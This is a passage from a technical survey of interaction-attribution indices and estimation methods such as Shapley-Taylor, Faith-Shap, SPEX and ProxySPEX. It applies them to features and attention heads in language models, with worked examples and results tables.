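Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, recommend a more intuitive formula, which in terms of the Möbius interactions is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{F(S)}{|S|}.$$

Each interaction is split equally among its members. After the split, nobody can tell where a part's score came from:

| Network | A only | B only | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
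|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B back each other up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Enouen and Liu proved that Shapley values can settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if no model in the class has interactions. As a practical check for explanations of inputs, they suggest using the same data to train a model that is a sum of one-variable functions. If this model is as accurate as the original, Shapley values are generally safe to use. For a network's components, the held-out ablation test described earlier is the equivalent check.

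### Averaging a pair's interaction over contexts

To score a group $S$, we can measure its interaction while some set $T$ of other parts is present and the rest are missing:

$$\Delta_S f(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}f(T\cup L).$$

For a pair, this is the usual four-run calculation. The Möbius interaction uses an empty $T$, and the joint ablations of the previous section used a $T$ that contained everything else. An index can also average over all possible $T$. Guillermo Owen proposed such an average for pairs in 1972, and Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, report that other researchers rediscovered it twenty years later. Its extension to groups of any size is the Shapley interaction index:

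$$I_{\text{Sh}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S f(T).$$

For a single part, this index is the Shapley value. For a larger group $S$, one can picture fusing its members into one player, adding all players in a random order, and measuring the interaction within $S$ when the fused player arrives.

*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Grabisch and Roubens, 1999) derives this index from the linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms and a recursive axiom. Under the recursive axiom, a group's interaction equals the interaction among its members other than $j$ when $j$ is always present, minus their interaction when $j$ is always absent. This matches the idea that two parts interact if one changes the effect of the other. But Fujimoto and colleagues call the axiom "tailor-made" and replaced it with a consistency condition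 on groups that behave like a single player.

The Banzhaf interaction index weights all contexts equally:

$$I_{\text{B}}(S)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S f(T).$$

Every other part is present with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. For single parts, the index does not satisfy efficiency, but it has a related property. If we merge two parts into one, the merged part's score is the sum of the two original scores.

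*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) generalises this index by replacing 1/2 with other probabilities, and interprets the Shapley interaction index as an average over the resulting family. Indices can then be compared by their choice of $p$, the probability with which the network's other parts are present when the pair is measured.

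### Scores that add up to the output

Shapley values already add up to the whole output, so adding pair scores from the Shapley interaction index overshoots. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, dropped the recursive axiom and required efficiency for the whole explanation instead. If $k$ is the highest order that the explanation includes, the scores of all groups with one to $k$ members must add up to $f(N)-f(\emptyset)$. Several indices satisfy this, so they added a further axiom on how to divide a pure AND of many parts. Groups smaller than $k$ get none of it, unless the group is exactly the set of parts in the AND. The only index with all five properties is

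$$I_{\text{ST}}(S)=\begin{cases}F(S) & \text{if } |S|<k,\\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_S f(T) & \text{if } |S|=k.\end{cases}$$

In the Shapley-Taylor index, scores below order $k$ are the Möbius interactions, and the scores at order $k$ also account for all higher-order interactions. The index is named after the Taylor series, which likewise has exact lower-order terms and a remainder at the highest order. When $k = 2$, the index scores a pair by adding the parts one at a time in a random order and measuring the pair's interaction when only the parts that came before both members are present.

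### Scores that best predict ablations

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, started from a different property of the Shapley value, which is that it solves a regression problem. They look for scores $E(T)$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\mu(S)\Big(f(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;|T|\le k}E(T)\Big)^2 .$$

The choice of weights $\mu$ determines the index. Faith-Shap uses

$$\mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

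and requires the fit to be exact when all parts are present and when none are. With $k=1$, the result is the ordinary Shapley value. Tsai and colleagues proved that this is the only best-fit index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Faith-Banzhaf weights all subsets equally and has no exact constraints, so it gives the best prediction when each part is removed with probability 1/2.

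In a three-way AND, each part has the same score $a$ and each pair the same score $b$, by symmetry. The fit must be exact for the full set, so $3a+3b=1$. The fit predicts $a$ with one part present and $2a+b$ with two, while the actual output is 0 in both cases. For $n=3$ these two cases have equal weight, so we minimise $a^2+(2a+b)^2$. Substituting $b=\tfrac13-a$ gives $a^2+(a+\tfrac13)^2$, which is smallest at $a=-\tfrac16$, so $b=\tfrac12$.

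The negative score corrects for the pair scores, which would otherwise make the prediction too high when two parts are present. It doesn't mean that a part lowers the output, which no part of an AND ever does.

### Fourier coefficients

The Fourier transform of $f$ uses a different set of building blocks. Each term depends only on whether an odd or even number of the parts in a group is present:

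$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}\hat f(T)\,\chi_T(S).$$

Here $\chi_T(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains an even number of the parts in $T$, and −1 if it contains an odd number. The coefficient $\hat f(T)$ is the average of $f(S)\,\chi_T(S)$ over all subsets $S$.

If each part is present with probability 1/2, these terms are uncorrelated. The variance of the output is therefore the sum of the squared non-constant coefficients, and dropping some terms doesn't change the best values of the others. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) lists the conversions to other indices. For example, the Banzhaf interaction index is a rescaled coefficient, $I_{\text B}(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\hat f(S)$.

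Fourier coefficients are also less sensitive to noise. Suppose each run has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. A Möbius interaction of order five adds and subtracts 32 runs, so its error has standard deviation $\sqrt{32}\,\sigma$, or about $5.7\sigma$. A Fourier coefficient averages over all $2^n$ runs, so its error has standard deviation $\sigma/2^{n/2}$.

The disadvantage of the Fourier expansion is that a simple function can have many terms. An AND of three parts has one Möbius interaction but eight Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/8. Single parts account for 3/7 of its variance, pairs for 3/7 and the triple for 1/7, even though the output depends only on whether all three parts are present.

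### One AND, seven descriptions

The table gives the scores up to order two for the three-way AND. The last two columns sum the terms that apply when all three parts are present (output 1) and when only two are present (output 0).

| Index | Constant | Each part | Each pair | All three present | Two present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | none | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 7/6 |
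| Banzhaf interaction | none | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9/4 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1/8 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Fourier | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 |

Only the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores add up to 1. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices describe each group separately, so the sum of their scores has no meaning. Faith-Banzhaf and the truncated Fourier sum are the same function in different notation, and that function is off from the true value by exactly 1/8 for every subset.

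Dhamdhere and colleagues considered repairing the Shapley interaction index by subtracting half of a part's pair scores from its Shapley value. They tested this on $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, where they expect each part's single score to be 1. The repaired score is $1-c/6$ (the paper prints $1-c/3$, which doesn't follow from its formula), so a large $c$ makes it negative, which they count as a fault. But for the AND $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, the repaired score is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, the same as in Faith-Shap. So a negative single score is a fault if people will read it by itself, but a necessary correction if they will add up the scores to predict an ablation.

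Three parts are too few to show all the differences between the indices. The next table gives the score of one pair inside larger ANDs, along with the probability $p$, under each index, that any other part is present when the pair's interaction is measured. The formulas for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap assume a highest order of two.

| Pair score | $p$ for the other parts | 3-way AND | 4-way AND | 10-way AND |
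|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | random, density $2(1-p)$ | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.022 |
| Banzhaf interaction, Faith-Banzhaf | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.004 |
| Faith-Shap | random, density $6p(1-p)$ | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.055 |
| Shapley interaction | random, uniform | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Joint ablation in the intact network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### When the signs disagree

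The choice of context matters most when a pair is synergistic in some contexts and redundant in others. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for 11 people. A group of $s$ people produces nothing if $s$ is 0 or 1, and $s-0.1\binom{s}{2}$ otherwise. The subtracted term reflects some chance that each pair won't get along. The interaction between two people is +1.9 when nobody else is present, since neither can do the task alone. It is −1.1 with one other person present and −0.1 with two or more.

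| Pair score | Weight on "nobody else there" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 18% | +0.10 |
| Shapley interaction | 10% | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 4.5% | −0.091 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.2% | −0.113 |

Tsai and colleagues argue that the answer should be close to −0.1, because that is how two people affect each other in most groups. That seems right for a question about typical groups. The Shapley-Taylor index instead credits each person with what they produce alone, which is nothing, so the pairs' values must add up to the whole output of 5.5.

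A vote among three parts, which outputs 1 if at least two are present, is harder to summarise. The interaction of a pair is +1 when the third part is missing and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these to zero, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find unexpected for a function in which interaction is central. The Banzhaf index and Faith-Shap also give zero, and Faith-Shap represents the vote as a sum with 1/3 for each part. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. None of these numbers shows that the sign flips, so for an important pair it is worth reporting the interaction in several contexts as well as the average.

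### How well the scores predict in practice

Kang and colleagues compared the indices on film reviews with a sentiment classifier, treating each word as a part. They masked random subsets of words and measured $R^2$ between the classifier's logit and the prediction from the scores:

| Words in review | Banzhaf value | Shapley value | Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | Faith-Shap, order 2 | Shapley-Taylor, order 2 |
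|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.30 |

Pair scores clearly help, but the design of the test partly determined how the indices ranked. The test masks each word with probability 1/2, which is exactly the weighting that Faith-Banzhaf optimises. Shapley values have to match the unmasked review, which for long reviews is very far from a typical half-masked one. The scores also come from a limited number of samples, so some of the error is estimation error.

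### Integrated Hessians

The indices so far need many ablations. If the parts are continuous inputs, such as pixel values or word embeddings, derivatives can replace them. Integrated Gradients, a standard method for scoring single inputs, moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

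The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee proposed Integrated Hessians in 2020, which applies the method to its own output. The score of input $j$ is itself a function of $x$, so one can ask how much input $i$ contributes to it. For two different inputs, the answer is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

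There is a similar formula for $\Gamma_{ii}$, with an extra term for the first derivative. All the entries together add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

For $f=x_1x_2x_3$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 everywhere, all nine entries $\Gamma_{ij}$ equal 1/9. Each pair appears twice, so its total is 2/9, and each single-input score $\Gamma_{ii}$ is 1/9. The single-input scores therefore add up to a third of the output, even though the function is a pure three-way product. For a product of two inputs, they add up to half. So a positive $\Gamma_{ii}$ is not evidence that input $i$ has an effect of its own.

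ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they don't exist. Sampling points along the path therefore detects no interactions. For the AND unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the kink halfway along. Treating the kink exactly gives $\Gamma_{12}=\Gamma_{21}=0.173$ and a single score of 0.327 for each input, and the four scores add up to 1. Sampling misses the kink and gives pair scores of 0 and single scores of 0.153, which leaves more than two thirds of the output unaccounted for.

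To fix this, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation, $\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\tfrac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, before computing the scores. With $\beta=10$, the pair score of the AND unit is about 0.17, close to the exact score. But too much smoothing changes the function. The ordinary four-run interaction of this unit is 1 with ReLU, 0.86 with $\beta=10$ and only 0.24 with $\beta=1$. It is therefore important to check that the smoothed network still gives the same outputs, including on ablated inputs. Transformers with smooth activation functions such as GELU or Swish don't need the replacement.

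### AND-OR interactions

All the ablation indices above describe redundancy awkwardly. A set of $k$ interchangeable backups, for example, needs $2^k-1$ Möbius terms. The AND-OR variant mentioned earlier needs only one, because it adds a second kind of building block, which is active when at least one member of a group is present:

$$f(S)=f(\emptyset)+\sum_{\emptyset\ne T\subseteq S}A(T)+\sum_{T\cap S\neq\emptyset}O(T).$$

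To compute the terms, one first splits the output into two functions, $f=f_{\text{and}}+f_{\text{or}}$. The AND terms $A(T)$ are the Möbius interactions of $f_{\text{and}}$, and the OR terms are

$$O(T)=-\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}f_{\text{or}}(N\setminus L).$$

This description keeps terms for groups of all sizes and relies on most of them being close to zero, whereas the earlier indices fold high-order interactions into low-order terms.

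With two kinds of terms there are about twice as many unknowns as outputs, so the description isn't unique. The usual choice is the split that makes the total absolute size of all terms as small as possible. For three backups, that is 1 with an OR term and 7 without, so the minimum picks the sensible answer. It doesn't always. Two independent parts worth 1 each satisfy

$$x+y=(x\text{ AND }y)+(x\text{ OR }y).$$

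Both sides have two terms with a total size of 2, so the criterion doesn't distinguish a purely additive pair from one with a synergy and a redundancy that cancel. When a pair has an AND term and an OR term of similar size, the ordinary four-run interaction is therefore worth checking. It is zero here.

### What the scores depend on

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the scores. The most consequential assumption is often what "absent" means. For inputs, the main options are to insert a fixed baseline, to draw the missing values from the data regardless of the remaining inputs (marginal removal), or to draw values that fit the remaining inputs (conditional removal).

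Suppose a model outputs $x$ and does not use $y$, but $y$ always equals $x$ in the data. Both are 1 for the current input and 0 on average. Under marginal removal, $y$ has no effect and no interaction with $x$. Under conditional removal, $x$ can be inferred from $y$, so the output is 0 when neither variable is known and 1 when either or both are known. The interaction is therefore −1, and $y$ gets a Shapley value of 1/2 even though the model does not use it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states more generally that Shapley-Taylor is guaranteed to give an unused variable a score of zero under marginal removal but not under conditional removal.

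Enouen and Liu nevertheless prefer conditional removal, because the other two options create inputs unlike any in the data and overemphasise the algebra of the model relative to the statistics of the data. I think the choice should depend on the question being asked. Conditional removal shows which information is redundant in the data, while marginal removal is better for finding out what a network does with its inputs, provided that the network still behaves sensibly on the artificial ones.

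The choice of index also affects how artificial the inputs are. Shapley-Taylor at order two measures a pair with a third of the other parts present on average, so most of the text is masked. A weighted Banzhaf index with $p=0.95$ stays much closer to normal inputs, but it can miss larger groups of backups. With three interchangeable backups, a pair shows redundancy only when the third is missing, so its score is −0.05 at $p=0.95$ and −0.5 at $p=0.5$.

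### Is there a right index?

Each set of axioms singles out one index, but it does so through a contested axiom: the recursive axiom, the rule for dividing an AND, or the requirement of a best fit. Scores for single inputs also vary by method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six such methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

If a function has no interactions above order two, a pair's interaction is the same in every context, so its Möbius, Shapley, Banzhaf, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores are all equal. A large gap between two of these scores, computed with the same removal rule and enough samples, is therefore evidence of higher-order interactions. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are none, since higher-order terms can cancel. Raising the maximum order helps, but Enouen and Liu proved that Faith-Shap mixes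 any interaction above its maximum order into the lower-order scores, just as the Shapley value mixes pair interactions into the scores of single features.

### From a score to a mechanism

An index depends only on a network's outputs under ablation, so two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways get the same scores. In several examples from the previous sections, negative interactions came from suppression or competition for attention rather than from backups. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the search for important combinations of inputs as a precursor to studying how the model computes with them.

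Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. The scores included a negative fourth-order interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the standard puzzle. This is plausible, but the score only shows that these words jointly push the model towards the wrong answer.

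Scores can also suggest experiments. For Llama 3.2 3B, many words in a final sentence about not having stretched had negative scores, even though the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. Deleting the sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This confirms the direction of the effect on the whole prompt, but finding the mechanism would require intervening inside the model.

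### Which index for which question

| Question | Suitable index | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does one component's effect depend on another in the working network? | Joint ablation with everything else intact | Misses redundancy that a third part covers |
| What does this exact group add beyond its subgroups? | Möbius interaction | Sensitive to noise, and uses heavily ablated networks |
| How strongly do two parts interact across many contexts? | Banzhaf or Shapley interaction index | Opposite signs can cancel, and scores don't add up to the output |
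| How can parts and pairs share out the whole output? | Faith-Shap | Single scores may be corrections rather than effects |
| How can they do so while single scores keep their meaning as effects in isolation? | Shapley-Taylor | The highest order absorbs everything above it |
| What will the output be after random ablations? | Faith-Banzhaf, or a fit at the ablation rate of interest | Needn't match the intact output |
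| How much of the variance comes from each order? | Fourier coefficients | One AND spreads over many terms |
| Which continuous inputs interact, when ablations are too expensive? | Integrated Hessians | Needs a smooth network, and counts part of a product as single effects |
| Which groups of parts are backups? | AND-OR interactions | The split isn't unique |

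## Estimating interactions among hundreds of parts

The indices above are defined for any number of parts, but a large network has too many groups to measure one by one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Butler and colleagues took 1.7 seconds to test one ablation of this model's heads on 120 multiple-choice questions. At that speed, measuring every pair would take about ten days, and measuring every triple would take nearly ten years.

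Researchers therefore estimate interactions from a few hundred to tens of thousands of ablations. Because the $2^n$ outputs of an arbitrary function could all be unrelated, this requires assumptions about the interactions, and those assumptions can be checked.

### Sparsity, low order and hierarchy

Most methods assume sparsity, meaning only a few interactions are large. To check this, one can sort the estimated interactions by size and count how many are needed to predict new ablations. For film reviews and image captions, Butler and colleagues needed only about 200 Fourier coefficients to match the accuracy of a much larger set. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all interactions were close to zero in 20 random inputs for each combination of language model and dataset. But it pools the inputs and divides by the largest interaction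 in the pool, so one input with a very strong interaction could make the rest look sparse. Checking each input separately is safer.

The second assumption is that the large interactions involve few parts. Kang and colleagues found that most involve fewer than five. One can check this by raising the surrogate's maximum order until its held-out $R^2$ stops improving, or by using the method of Saunshi and colleagues to estimate the variance at each order without a surrogate. Low order also helps keep the Fourier expansion sparse, because an AND of ten parts has 1,024 terms.

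Some methods also assume hierarchy, which means that when a group has a large coefficient, so do its subgroups. Butler and colleagues measure this with the direct subset rate. They take the groups with the $k$ largest Fourier coefficients and, for each one, compute the fraction of its members whose removal leaves another of these groups. The rate is the average of these fractions. If the four largest coefficients are the constant, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 7/8.

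On 20 inputs from the review and caption tasks, the rate was above 80% for every $k$ tested. The coefficients came from SPEX, which doesn't assume hierarchy, with runs added until it reached an $R^2$ of 0.9. The constant counts as fully hierarchical, and so does every single part when the constant is on the list, which can easily inflate the rate. By a stricter measure, nearly 100% of the groups could be built up one part at a time without leaving the list, so the larger groups were hierarchical too.

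Fourier coefficients can be hierarchical even when the parts have no effects of their own. A pure AND passes the test for hierarchy perfectly because all its subgroups have equally large coefficients, and so does a set of interchangeable backups. Functions like XOR fail because the average effect of each part is zero, as in the four-string problem from the section on attention.

### Sampling without a surrogate

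SHAP-IQ, which Fumagalli and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes none of these assumptions. It relies on the fact that an interaction index is a weighted sum of the outputs for all subsets, which random subsets can estimate. For the Banzhaf interaction of a pair, with each part kept with probability 1/2, the estimate is the average over runs of

$$\begin{cases} +4f(S) & \text{if both parts or neither are present,}\\ -4f(S) & \text{if exactly one is present.}\end{cases}$$

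Every run contributes to the estimate for every pair, but the estimates are noisy. If the outputs are all close to 10, each run contributes about +40 or −40, and the standard error after $m$ runs is about $40/\sqrt m$. Estimating an interaction of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 would take 160,000 runs. Subtracting 10 from every output would remove most of this noise, but not the part caused by other components' effects.

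*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) bounds the noise in estimates of the Shapley interaction index when all subset sizes are equally likely. With $n$ parts and $m$ runs, the variance is at most proportional to $(\log n)/m$ for single parts and $n^{s-1}/m$ for groups of $s\ge2$ parts. The bound for triples therefore grows with the square of the number of parts.

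The number of groups is also a problem. Even if none of 523,776 pairs interacted, the largest estimate would typically be about five standard errors from zero. According to Kang and colleagues, methods that list every group are practical only up to about 20 parts. The formula itself works for more, but with 20 parts one can still check the answer by running all 1,048,576 subsets.

### SPEX: decoding which parts interact

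SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, finds the large Fourier coefficients without listing all the groups. It chooses the ablations so that the outputs reveal which parts are involved:

1. Choose eight random sets of parts. Combining them in every possible way gives $2^8 = 256$ ablations. Run the network on each.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. This gives 256 numbers, or bins, each of which is the sum of many of the network's coefficients. A group's bin depends on whether it shares an odd or even number of parts with each of the eight sets.
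3. Repeat the runs with a fixed set of parts flipped in every ablation, so that present parts become absent and vice versa. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped parts. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, its sign changes show which group it belongs to.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other bins, which may leave further bins with only one. Three independent choices of the eight sets make it likely that a coefficient is alone in at least one of them.

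Step 3 is easiest to see when the group is a single part. If 1,023 parts are numbered in binary, ten flips can identify the part. Flip $i$ contains every part whose $i$th digit is 1, so the pattern of sign changes gives the part's number in binary. For groups of up to $t$ parts, Kang and colleagues use BCH codes, which engineers developed to correct errors in transmitted data. These need about $t\log_2 n$ flips for $n$ parts.

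With $t=5$, the total is about $3\times256\times5\times\log_2 n$ runs, which is 26,000 for 100 parts and 38,000 for 1,000. Over the same range, the number of five-part groups rises from 75 million to 8 trillion.

The method also depends on sparsity, because decoding starts with large coefficients that are alone in their bins. With 100 large coefficients, a given one has a 68% chance of being alone in its bin and only about a 3% chance of sharing a bin in all three designs. With 1,000, the chance of sharing a bin in all three designs rises to 94%, so decoding would rarely get started. Real networks also have many small coefficients that act as noise, and the older algorithm that SPEX is based on failed on every problem in the paper until Kang and colleagues modified it.

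On long inputs, SPEX predicted the effects of random masks up to 20% better than methods that assign one score to each part. It also did well on HotpotQA, a question set in which annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction was among the three sentences they had marked.

### ProxySPEX: fitting trees first

ProxySPEX, from Butler and colleagues, replaces the designed ablations with random ones and uses hierarchy to reduce their number:

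1. Remove each part with probability 1/2 and record the output. Repeat this for many random masks.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. A decision tree predicts the output through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as "is part 7 present?", and each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. Cross-validation sets the size and number of trees.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, which requires no further runs of the network, and keep the largest, typically about 200.
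4. Refit these coefficients to the recorded outputs if that lowers the cross-validation error.

Trees suit hierarchical functions because they grow one split at a time. For an AND of A and B, splitting on A already improves the prediction, and the next split can then use B. For an XOR, splitting on A alone doesn't improve the prediction. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on an artificial function with ten coefficients, each for a random group of five parts, and none for the subgroups. Trees did poorly even though the function was extremely sparse.

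Their main test used four datasets, with a separate surrogate for each input:

| Dataset | Inputs tested | Parts | Number of parts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | words | 256–512 | logit for "positive" |
| HotpotQA | 50 | sentences | 64–128 | perplexity of the original answer |
| DROP (questions on a passage) | 50 | words | 256–512 | perplexity of the original answer |
| MS-COCO (captioned images) | 50 | image patches and words | 60–85 | image–text matching loss |

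The ProxySPEX experiments used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks for an input with $n$ parts, which is 768 to 3,072 for 64 sentences. They compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX explained the outputs about 15% to 25% better on average. LASSO stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving, as one would expect if the rest of the variance came from interactions.

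ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX on reviews and captions with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on captions, because its trees also take time to fit. The speedup should be larger when each model run takes longer.

These tests measure how well the surrogates predict the model's output when half of the input's parts are missing. Another test started from the intact input and used each method to choose the parts whose removal would change the output most. Removing the parts ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those LASSO chose. This is better evidence that the interactions matter in normal operation.

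Butler and colleagues also applied the method to many more parts, the 50,000 training images of an image dataset. They used 300,000 networks that other researchers had already trained on random halves of the data. Many of the redundant pairs the method found were near-duplicate images. But one pair it identified as synergistic also consisted of redundant images. Butler and colleagues attribute this to strong higher-order interactions involving the same images.

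### Correcting the surrogate

ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the fitted trees, which may differ from those of the network. ProxySHAP, the method Thies and colleagues proposed in May 2026, can correct for the difference. Because the indices are linear,

$$\text{interaction in the network} = \text{interaction in the trees} + \text{interaction in the trees' error}.$$

The method computes the first term exactly and estimates the second by sampling, as SHAP-IQ does. If the trees fit well, their errors are small, and so is the sampling noise.

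The exact term is simple to compute. Each leaf of a tree applies when certain parts are present and others absent. If the path to a leaf tests $d$ parts and the leaf predicts $c$, it adds $\pm c/2^{d-s}$ to the Banzhaf interaction of any group of $s$ parts on the path. The sign is negative if an odd number of the group's parts must be absent. For example, a leaf that predicts 8 when A and B are present and C is absent adds 4 to the pair AB and −4 to the pair AC. Pairs that never occur on the same path get zero. This formula avoids the Fourier step of ProxySPEX, which can require computation that grows exponentially with the depth of the trees.

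The correction can also make the result worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it when there are fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of runs is much larger than $n^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the highest order estimated. For triples among 1,024 heads, the second condition requires far more than a million runs. When they explained how the image–text model CLIP matches captions to pictures, using 60 to 72 parts, the explanations took about ten times as long to compute with the correction and were no better.

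Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, often by orders of magnitude. For problems with up to 25 parts, Thies and colleagues computed the true interactions by running the model on every subset of parts. For many larger problems, they explained tree-based models, whose interactions can be computed exactly, but this may favour a surrogate that is also made of trees. They point out that the advantage held for other kinds of models, including transformers. None of the datasets used attention heads as parts, so it is unclear how well ProxySHAP would work inside a language model.

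### Interactions between heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in three blocks of three layers in Llama-3.1-8B (the first, middle and last). Each block has 96 heads. For each block, they removed 5,000 random subsets of heads, one subset at a time, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 questions about US history. They used the fitted surrogate to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning, and tested the pruned model on the remaining 111 questions.

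The heads that ProxySPEX chose gave higher test accuracy than those LASSO chose in every block and at every level. They also did better than the best of 5,000 random subsets. With 111 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the consistency of the result is more convincing than any single gap.

Interactions accounted for a much larger share of the variance in the later blocks, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer. These heads do not receive each other's output, but they can interact through a component that takes their sum as input, such as a feed-forward layer.

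The ablation rule could also produce interactions within a layer. When Butler and colleagues removed heads, they scaled up the remaining heads in that layer. With 16 of 32 heads left, each is scaled by a factor of 2, and removing one more raises the factor for the other 15 to 2.13. A head's effect therefore depends on how many others in its layer are missing, even if the network is otherwise additive. The rule is the same at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase with depth, but it makes the size of the within-layer share hard to interpret. Measuring accuracy rather than logits makes it harder still.

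### Finding important heads without interactions

Finding only the heads that matter most for a task may not require estimating interactions. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, assume that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up, and treat all interactions as noise. Under these assumptions, by the theory of compressed sensing, finding $k$ important heads among $N$ takes a number of runs proportional to $k\log(N/k)$, which can be far below $N$.

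They ablate 1% to 5% of all heads at a time, in such a way that every head is missing about equally often, and measure accuracy on 100 questions. They fit a LASSO to the results and remove the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the intact model scores 78.5%, the results were:

| Way of choosing five heads | Model runs | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
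|---|---|---|
| Remove the worst head, then search again | 5,120 | −55.4 |
| Test every head once | 1,024 | −47.9 |
| Compressed sensing, average of three seeds | 100 | −40.6 |
| Compressed sensing, average of three seeds | 300 | −52.4 |
| Random heads | 0 | −6.0 |

Accuracy on general language tests fell by only one or two points with the heads that compressed sensing found. The method also found heads for coding, swearing and rhyming, and it worked in six models. But the run counts don't include the search for good settings. Trying all nine recommended combinations of settings separately would take 1,800 runs, more than testing every head once.

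Bair and colleagues also compared their method with ProxySPEX on the same task:

| | ProxySPEX | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Heads searched | 96 | 1,024 |
| Model runs | 500 | 300 |
| Change on GSM8K | −41.9 | −41.1 |
| Change on simple arithmetic | −61.2 | −61.2 |

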